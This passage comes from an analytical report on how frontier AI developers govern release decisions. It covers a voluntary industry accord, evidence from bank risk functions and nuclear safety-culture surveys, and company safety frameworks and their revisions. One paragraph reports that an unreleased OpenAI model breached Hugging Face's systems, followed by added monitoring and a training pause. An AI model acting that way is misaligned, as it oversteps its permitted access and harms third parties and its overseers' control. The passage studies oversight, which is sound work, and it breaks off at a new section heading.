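Internal audit has no clear place in this list. The committee is supposed to receive reports from "the internal and external auditors and evaluators", but none of the other layers explicitly includes an internal auditor. The internal team might be meant to fill that role. If so, it would be checking repairs that it was also responsible for getting done. The accord also does not require the team to be independent of management, so a company could satisfy the wording with one that reports to the chief technology officer.

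The accord also does not specify who can stop a release. If the external auditor found that the filter failed in one language, the board committee would have to ensure that the company fixed it, but the company could launch first and fix it in July. None of the four layers requires a company to name the executive responsible for a particular risk.

The accord also doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, though her firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. Each company mainly polices itself, and the only joint commitment is to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump nevertheless told reporters that the companies would be "policing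 each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Some deadlines were set on 3 December, when administration officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

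Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess, which is a slightly odd order. There may be a good reason for it, since the auditor could advise on what can be tested, but an auditor who helps design the controls is poorly placed to judge them. The board's deadline is also the least firm, although the board is the only layer with authority over the chief executive.

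These are promises to create a structure, so they do not yet show how it works. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and its report may add some detail. The accord also raises the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

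The accord is a notable step for Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code but has now publicly promised board oversight and external assessment. The developers that signed the Code had already accepted more specific rules on who monitors risk and how to justify a release.

### What banks can teach AI developers

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. There is some evidence on internal audit, but it is weak. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units in the same company. The sample is small, and managers who have just been through an audit may perceive a fall in risk that hasn't happened.

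*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) is a better study that looks at the strength of the risk function alone. It covers just over seventy large, listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company on the standing of its chief risk officer, including whether it had one, whether that person was among its best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and on how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured tail risk, the size of a company's losses on its worst days, as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

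Companies with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. Over the whole period, a higher risk-function score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks might both pay their risk officers well and make safer loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would change little. Using the previous year's score helps to rule out the possibility that losses led banks to strengthen their risk functions, but not that a change in attitude affected both the losses and the risk functions. The study also measures losses to shareholders, whereas an AI developer could impose large losses on other people while its share price rose. Nor does an AI developer have a daily measure of how dangerous its models are. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that a powerful risk officer would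 help at an AI developer, but no basis for estimating how much.

### The charge of false comfort

British banks had risk functions and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis. After a scandal over the rigging of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the commission concluded that the three lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that banks had blurred responsibilities, that much of the system had become box-ticking, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

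Schuett quotes a blunt criticism of shared responsibility: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At an AI developer, the research lead may take more chances because the head of safety will check her work, while the head of safety may assume that internal audit would have noticed a serious weakness in the tests.

One reply is that banks implemented the model badly. For this reason, Schuett treats past scandals as only weak evidence against the model. He also treats its popularity as only weak evidence for it, since companies may keep using it out of habit. The reply is plausible, but a supporter could make it after any failure, whatever the cause. To be convincing, it should come with a description of good implementation that someone could check a company against before the next failure.

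Other critics have tried to fix the model by adding lines. One proposal adds a fourth line of regulators and external auditors who work closely with internal audit, and another has five lines. Schuett reports the objection that extra lines would make the model too complicated. The arithmetic above also suggests that extra lines add little if they depend on the same information.

Ellul and Yerramilli's bank study is compatible with the commission's criticism. They measured whether a bank's chief risk officer had high pay and rank, and whether the board's risk committee was active, which are close to the qualities that the commission found missing. They did not test whether the bank had three lines on its organisation chart. A developer that copies the chart but appoints a junior head of safety has therefore adopted the part of the model with the least evidence behind it.

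### Named senior managers

The commission wanted individuals to be responsible for specific parts of a bank, so that executives could no longer blame a collective failure. This led to the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together.

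If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove they had taken such steps. The government dropped that requirement before the regime began, which made the regime fairer to managers and harder to enforce.

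The case of the British bank TSB shows how the regime can apply to technology. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from its main IT supplier that the supplier was ready. An executive at a deployer who accepted an AI company's claims about a model without checking them could face a similar complaint.

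At a UK insurer that uses AI to sort claims, a regulator should be able to identify the senior manager whose area includes the model. Being identifiable gives that manager a personal reason to ask hard questions before the insurer buys the model. It could also encourage managers to collect paperwork that protects them without making customers safer. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because the accountability regime began for all UK banks at once, leaving no similar UK banks outside it for comparison.

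### Directors' duty of oversight

The UK regime focuses on people in approved roles at financial firms. In the United States, the main legal pressure on a board to oversee risk comes from company law, especially that of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. SpaceX, a signatory of the accord, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

The duty takes its name from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over allegations that it made illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued its directors for failing to prevent this. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

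In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith rather than just carelessness or poor judgement, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

Shareholders' claims that a board failed in its oversight do sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for managers to report to it on food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed because food safety was central to an ice cream company's business. A court might view the safety of an AI model the same way.

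The board committee in the accord would help directors show that they had a reporting system, but it would also make it harder for them to claim ignorance. If the committee received the head of safety's objection on 30 May and did nothing, her memo could become evidence against its members. That risk gives the committee a good reason to read the memo, but it may also tempt executives to raise later problems by telephone to avoid leaving a written record.

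Even a successful claim would do little for the public, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company, not to the people whose networks the model helped someone attack. Delaware courts are also much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for accepting a business risk that turned out badly. California's SB 53 may therefore make a difference, because a large developer that violates its published safety framework now also breaks the law. Its directors would face more legal risk for ignoring warnings of such a violation than for approving a lawful but reckless launch.

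## What companies commit to in their published safety frameworks

The legal risk directors run by ignoring their company's safety framework depends on what the company promised in it. The head of safety in the previous section, who wanted to delay a launch by two weeks, could probably block the launch at Anthropic, but at OpenAI her group could only recommend a delay. At several other developers, the published documents do not make clear who would decide.

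### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the central role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who implements the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees resources, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Since both must approve the report, the officer should be able to block a plan by refusing. But Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree, or who can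 dismiss the officer. The officer's veto would be weaker if the chief executive had that power.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, normally receive the report after the decision. But they must approve the decision themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could easily convince itself of that argument.

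The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, but the trust must only be consulted and has no veto. Its main power is over the board. Directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority, according to Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They add that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override the trust. An outsider therefore can't tell how long the trust could resist investors who wanted a launch. Yoshino and Lemos would prefer a body with irrevocable funding, members whom the company can remove only for cause, and published decisions. They have a stake in that model because they sit on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions,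 but anyone can check whether the trust's agreement is public.

Anthropic's speak-up channel partly compensates for the officer's many roles. Without the channel, the officer who approved a release would also judge complaints about it. Staff can report a breach anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones.

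### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

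The head of safety could therefore fail to persuade the chief executive on 30 May and still get her delay if the committee acted before 1 June. A board may find such power hard to use, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, when it dismissed the company's chief executive and he returned within days.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would strengthen the group by giving it a veto, but any veto could lead executives to treat safety as someone else's job. A more modest reform would require leadership to notify the committee of every override before launch, as in the procedure in the previous section.

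In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not name the person who accepts the risk and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

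Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. The separation may matter because a promise made only in a company's voluntary policy may be harder to enforce in court than one in its SB 53 framework.

### Other developers

The Index's reviewers found much less about who decides at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Company | Who decides on a release? | Who could overrule them? |
|---|---|---|
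| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, where the trust's appointees hold a majority |
| OpenAI | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee, by delaying the release |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear whether any body can halt deployment without executive leadership |
| Meta | Company management | The framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions |
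| xAI | Not defined | The framework includes no advisory, audit or oversight body |

Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a Frontier AI Governance Board in its 2025 framework. The board is made up of G42 staff, including the chief responsible AI officer and the general counsel, so it resembles OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than a committee of directors.

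### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues published it in December 2025 and later revised it. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

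One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% because each mentioned a related role without describing it fully. The other eight companies scored zero. A grader might withhold the last 25 points from Anthropic because it currently describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", which does not guarantee that the person is an executive or independent of the teams that build the models.

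Each score then counts towards the company's total according to its weight. If the risk officer criterion made up 5% of the governance score (an invented figure), Anthropic's 75% would contribute

0.05 × 75 = 3.75 percentage points.

The twelve companies' governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, with a median of 20%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. A company could score 75% on governance, known as the "peer ceiling", by adopting the commitments of whichever company scored highest on each criterion.

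Governance had the widest gap between the median and the ceiling of any area the researchers measured, at 55 points. The gap for risk analysis was only 22 points, because even the best commitments there were poor. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on established precedents from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, developers could appoint a risk officer, for example, without waiting for the science to mature.

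SaferAI cautions that a framework may understate or overstate what a company does. Large technology companies generally have internal auditors, as Schuett noted, so a company that scored zero for internal audit may just not have mentioned them in its framework. A company can also describe a powerful risk officer and then ignore that person. The researchers assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their scores are best read as measures of what outsiders could hold a company to. The scores are low even by that standard, and the researchers conclude that current frameworks may be better understood as tools for companies' own use than for external accountability.

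### Where the AI Safety Index disagrees

The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on much broader evidence, including news reports, company surveys and safety tests as well as published policies. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the evidence as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

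| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

SaferAI and the institute use the word "governance" for different things. Three of the institute's four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. The institute covers risk owners, independent oversight and safety-oriented culture in one of the four indicators under safety frameworks, and publishes no separate grade for them. A company could therefore appoint a chief risk officer without much effect on its governance grade.

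The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Scoring only Meta's framework would have missed these cases. The reviewers also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba fell short of their policies. They had little evidence about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and they disagreed about how much credit a company deserves for having no reported cases of retaliation.

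The two methods also treat missing documents differently. The institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- for safety frameworks even though neither has published one, partly because both have dedicated safety teams. SaferAI's method would have had nothing to score. Among the companies both groups assessed, both put Anthropic ahead, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence when they graded the frameworks.

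SaferAI's scores are easier to check than the Index's grades because each comes with a quotation and a reason. The institute that publishes the Index keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so a C could mean that they all chose C or that they were split between B and D. The institute also can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits that focusing on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. The Index is therefore more useful for spotting gaps between a company's policy and its conduct, and SaferAI's study for finding commitments the company hasn't made.

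### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* after SaferAI published its study. As it stood in 2025, the policy committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put required safeguards in place. This obligation did not depend on what other developers did.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It firmly commits to delay only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers or greatly accelerate AI progress, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no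 competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model a month ahead of two rivals, one with strong safeguards and the other with almost none. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but that does not commit it to pausing.

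Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It admits that this has not yet happened. The Index's reviewers object that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. If two developers each promise to stop only when the other does, both can continue without breaking their promises. The reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

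Conditional promises could still work if companies could verify what the others were doing, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how others would respond if one company paused. Anthropic's argument is strong if rivals would simply overtake that company, but the old promise was worth more than Anthropic now assumes if a pause would push regulators or rivals to act. The new policy may well be more honest if Anthropic would never have paused alone, but it also gives the board fewer commitments to hold the chief executive to.

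### Telling adaptation from weakening

Companies need to revise their frameworks as models and tests change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when companies don't publish and explain their changes. Anthropic makes comparison easier by publishing past versions with the changes marked.

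To check whether a company has weakened a safety commitment, an outsider can start by looking for something that would have broken the old version but would not break the new one. If such a case exists, the new commitment is weaker, even if the company had a good reason to change it. Judging whether the change was justified requires evidence about the world as well as the text.

| Date | Anthropic's change | Is the promise weaker? | Its stated reason |
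|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, up from three | Yes | Frequent testing left less time for thorough testing |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders | Yes | The relevant threats do not warrant it |
| February 2026 | Firm commitments to delay depend on competitors | Yes | A developer that pauses alone could make the world less safe |
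| April 2026 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | No, stronger | None in the changelog |
| July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Yes | Some information is too sensitive to share widely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report | No, stronger | None, though its previous report already met this standard |

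The October 2024 change to less frequent but more thorough testing is probably adaptation, since it may find more faults. An outsider could check this by comparing test reports from before and after the change. It is also plausible to share unredacted reports with fewer people, because a growing company has more people who could leak them. But limiting access also removes potential critics, since Anthropic relies on its staff to object if a public report leaves out too much.

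Anthropic relaxed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A company that loosens a rule just before the rule takes effect should have to provide stronger evidence than one that does so a year earlier. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have missed the standard, and its reasoning about insiders may be right.

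A company can narrow its commitments without rewording them by changing a definition they rely on, and such changes are easy to miss. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the part of the threshold that concerns the pace of progress would not be met if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. But the threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so narrowing it narrowed the conditions under which the commitments to delay apply and Anthropic must seek an outside review of a heavily redacted report.

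A company's own summary is a poor substitute for this comparison. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. An Index reviewer criticised the same revision for letting OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can tighten one clause and add an exception to another.

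### OpenAI's rewrite after August 2026

OpenAI has been changing its practice before updating its framework. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The company also announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

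Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing overhead. If that figure is right, it is better evidence of commitment than a new paragraph in the framework, because computing power used for monitoring is not available for training or customers. OpenAI's pause also shows that a developer may stop some work even without a firm public promise to do so. The old framework may therefore understate OpenAI's current practice on both monitoring and pausing.

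OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about how risky a system is. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to customers. By then, OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

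These are substantial changes, but blog posts are weaker commitments than a framework. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group oversees the whole process. "May" could be loose drafting or mean that the group no longer reviews every decision. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by the time of that post, so outsiders can't yet compare the old and new rules.

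OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, which contains the detail on who makes decisions, but it may not have to explain the changes when it publishes the new version. Its promise to publish and justify material changes, in line with SB 53, covers only its Frontier Governance Framework.

It is also unclear who will carry out the new rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The May framework lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, but this doesn't show whether that person still has a team.

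## What surveys and interviews show about safety culture

Publishing the name of the person who decides on a release doesn't show whether engineers would bring that person bad news. The most direct way to find out is to ask the engineers. Psychologists have asked workers in factories, hospitals and power plants this kind of question for more than forty years, and their results give some idea of what a staff survey at an AI developer could show.

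### How answers become a score

Dov Zohar developed an early safety climate questionnaire in 1980 to measure how important workers thought safe conduct was at their company. In a review of the field, Griffin and Curcuruto quote his definition of climate as a "unified set of cognitions" that workers hold about safety. Zohar used the 40-item questionnaire to study 20 industrial organisations in Israel and found that workers at the same company tended to agree. Companies with better scores also tended to have safety programmes that inspectors considered more effective.

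Later questionnaires work in much the same way. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) asked staff at US nuclear plants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Another statement was about being afraid to report their own mistakes to a supervisor. The Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, which Kines (2011) and other Nordic researchers developed, has 50 items across seven topics.

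Researchers usually average each person's answers and then average those scores across each group. The group average is only meaningful if the members broadly agree. Suppose five people at an AI developer rate the statement "safety takes priority over launch dates". Answers of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 average 5, and so do answers of 7, 7, 7, 3 and 1, but in the second group nobody's answer is close to the average. The average also hides the most important answers if the two low scores come from the people who test the model.

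One common measure of agreement compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers).

On a 7-point scale, random answers have a variance of 4. The first set of answers has a variance of 0.5, so its agreement is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875, above the usual minimum of 0.70. The second set has a variance of 8, which gives a negative result that researchers treat as no agreement.

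### Psychological safety differs between teams

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied team psychological safety, a narrower concept than safety climate. She defined it as a shared belief that "the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking", such as admitting an error or asking for help. One survey item was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and agreeing with it lowered the score.

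Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at one manufacturing company. Differences between teams accounted for about 39% of the variation in their answers on psychological safety. Teams that felt safer were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and the managers who received a team's work tended to rate its performance more highly if it did these things. The study measured learning and performance, not accidents, so it supports only part of the case for a speak-up culture.

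In an earlier study of hospitals, Edmondson found similar differences in how nurses treated medication errors. A nurse in one team told her that mistakes were so serious that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" The first team would probably have more recorded errors, so a hospital that ranked teams by that count could punish the more honest one.

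Differences between whole organisations can be much smaller. Morrow and colleagues' figures for nuclear plants imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between plants. Each plant's average was still fairly stable because it combined about 46 people's answers. But a single score for an AI developer could hide the fact that its testing team is frightened if most other employees are content.

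Managers' answers can also raise the average score. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes surveys at organisations that run reactors, process nuclear material or clean up contaminated sites. With rare exceptions, managers had a more positive view of safety culture than the people doing the work. A developer should therefore report managers' answers separately and be cautious about any assessment that relies mainly on interviews with executives.

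### Do better scores go with fewer accidents?

People and groups who report a better safety climate tend to have fewer accidents and injuries, but the relationship is modest. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies, many of which measured climate. It expressed the relationship as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when a better reported climate goes with fewer accidents and injuries.

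For individual perceptions of climate the correlation was −.14, across 27,639 people. For group scores it was −.39, across 421 groups. As a rough guide, take 100 groups with better-than-median climates. If climate and accidents were unrelated, about 50 of these groups would have fewer accidents than the median group. A correlation of −.39 raises that to about 63, and a correlation of −.14 only to about 54. (This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which accident counts often don't.)

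Group scores may correlate more strongly with accidents than individual scores because an individual's accidents depend heavily on luck, and because averaging removes some of the quirks in how people answer. For groups, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −.42 when the accident data came from medical or official records, and −.21 when groups reported their own accidents. The stronger result from records makes it unlikely that the whole relationship arises because gloomy workers report both a bad climate and more accidents. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain, though, because only 63 groups reported their own accidents.

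### Which came first?

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues combined measured safety climate and accidents at about the same time, and the accidents had often happened before the survey. If a worker loses a finger in March and her colleagues fill in a questionnaire in June, the accident may have lowered their score, so a low score doesn't show that a poor climate caused the accident.

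*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) analyzed injuries before and after the safety climate survey separately and left out studies where the timing was unclear. Group climate scores had a correlation of −.29 with injuries before the survey and −.24 with injuries after it. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that injuries affect climate more than climate affects injuries. Clarke (2006) had found the opposite pattern, −.22 before the survey and −.33 after it, but had mixed individual and group scores.

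Climate therefore seems to predict later injuries, but not reliably in every setting. The 11 samples behind the figure of −.24 varied so much that Beus and colleagues could not rule out settings where the relationship is zero or slightly positive. Prediction also weakened as the follow-up period got longer. A developer that surveys its staff once a year, but reorganises its teams and releases several models between surveys, should not put much weight on last year's score.

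Survey results also depend on which questions are asked. Workers' views of management's commitment to safety were among the best predictors of later injuries, with a correlation of −.30. Many questionnaires also asked how dangerous the job was, which inflated the relationship with injuries, because roofers can know their work is dangerous even when their employer manages safety well. Similarly, an AI developer that wants to learn about its safety culture needs to ask staff how managers respond to danger, because asking whether its models are dangerous will only tell it about the models.

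Accident records can also be incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. A factory where workers are afraid to report injuries may therefore record few accidents, which would make the link between safety climate and harm look weaker than it is.

These results are also hard to apply to AI because the workers in these studies were often the people who would get hurt, so they had a strong personal reason to notice danger. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's network, the victims will be patients who have never met the developer's staff.

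### The US nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because a serious accident could harm many people outside the plant. Such accidents are too rare to use as a measure of safety, so Morrow and colleagues used warning signs, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. They worked for the US nuclear regulator and an industry body, which gave them access to detailed data on each plant.

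In the summer of 2010, researchers randomly selected about 100 people at each of 63 nuclear power sites, which made up 97% of the country's operating sites. Of those invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 people gave usable answers. Random selection prevented managers from choosing the most loyal staff, but people with complaints may have been more or less willing to respond than others.

The researchers then compared each site's average score with its performance in the same year and the next.

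| Measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Human error rate | −.36 | −.22 (not significant) |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −.23 (not significant) | −.30 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 (not significant) | −.31 |
| Accidents to staff | .01 (not significant) | −.25 (not significant) |

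Across 11 performance measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall survey score were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so the scores were clearly related to plant performance. But a plant that was badly run in 2010 was probably still badly run in 2011, so the survey may have reflected problems that managers and inspectors already knew about. In that case, it would add little warning of new ones.

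The overall score predicted unplanned shutdowns but did not significantly predict staff accidents in either year. Preventing staff accidents and keeping a reactor stable may depend on partly different habits. The shutdown result is more relevant to an AI developer, because few people expect language models to cause workplace injuries.

The average score was 5.61 out of 7, so staff at most plants were fairly positive. An AI developer could truthfully report a similar score and still rank near the bottom of its industry. To interpret such a score, outsiders would need results from other developers that used the same questions and selected staff in the same way.

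### Snorre A: a good survey before a near-disaster

On 28 November 2004, gas began escaping from the seabed beneath Snorre A, a floating oil and gas platform off Norway, while its crew worked on an old well. A spark could have ignited the gas under the platform. Most of the more than 200 people on board left by helicopter. Those who stayed pumped heavy drilling mud into the well until the gas stopped the next day, and nobody was hurt.

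Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found serious failures at every level of the operator, Statoil, both onshore and on the platform. People had not followed the company's requirements, had assessed the risks poorly, and had worked without adequate barriers to keep the gas in the well. Managers had not been involved enough. The authority concluded that only luck had prevented a major accident.

Yet staff had given favourable answers in a safety culture survey before the blowout. Antonsen (2009), in *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, compared the survey with the investigations and found that they seemed to describe two different organisations. He doubted that a questionnaire alone could predict accidents or reveal much about culture.

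The survey recorded what people thought about safety in general, while the investigators reconstructed how people had planned and carried out one operation, so the two can differ even if everyone was honest. A worker may believe that safety comes first and that colleagues follow procedures, and still take part in a plan that leaves a well without enough barriers. Once a shortcut has become normal, people no longer see it as one, so they won't mention it in a questionnaire.

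The agreement measure is also limited because strong agreement shows that people share a view of their workplace, not that the view is correct. At the developer whose team tested its filter only in English, every member could have strongly agreed that "we test our models thoroughly", and no staff survey would have found the fault.

The investigation is still evidence against the survey, because working without adequate barriers is dangerous whether or not gas escapes. But it is fair to criticize the use of accident reports to judge culture. The investigators knew a blowout had occurred, so they looked for failures and were likely to find some. A similar investigation of a platform without a blowout might also have found missed procedures.

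A better defence is that Snorre A is only one case. With a correlation of −.39, about 37 of every 100 groups with better-than-median climates would still have more accidents than the median group. Researchers should therefore expect some organisations with good scores to have serious accidents, so Antonsen's case is compatible with the statistical studies. A low score is a good reason to investigate a company, but companies should not be exempted from investigation because they scored well.

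### What AI staff have told interviewers

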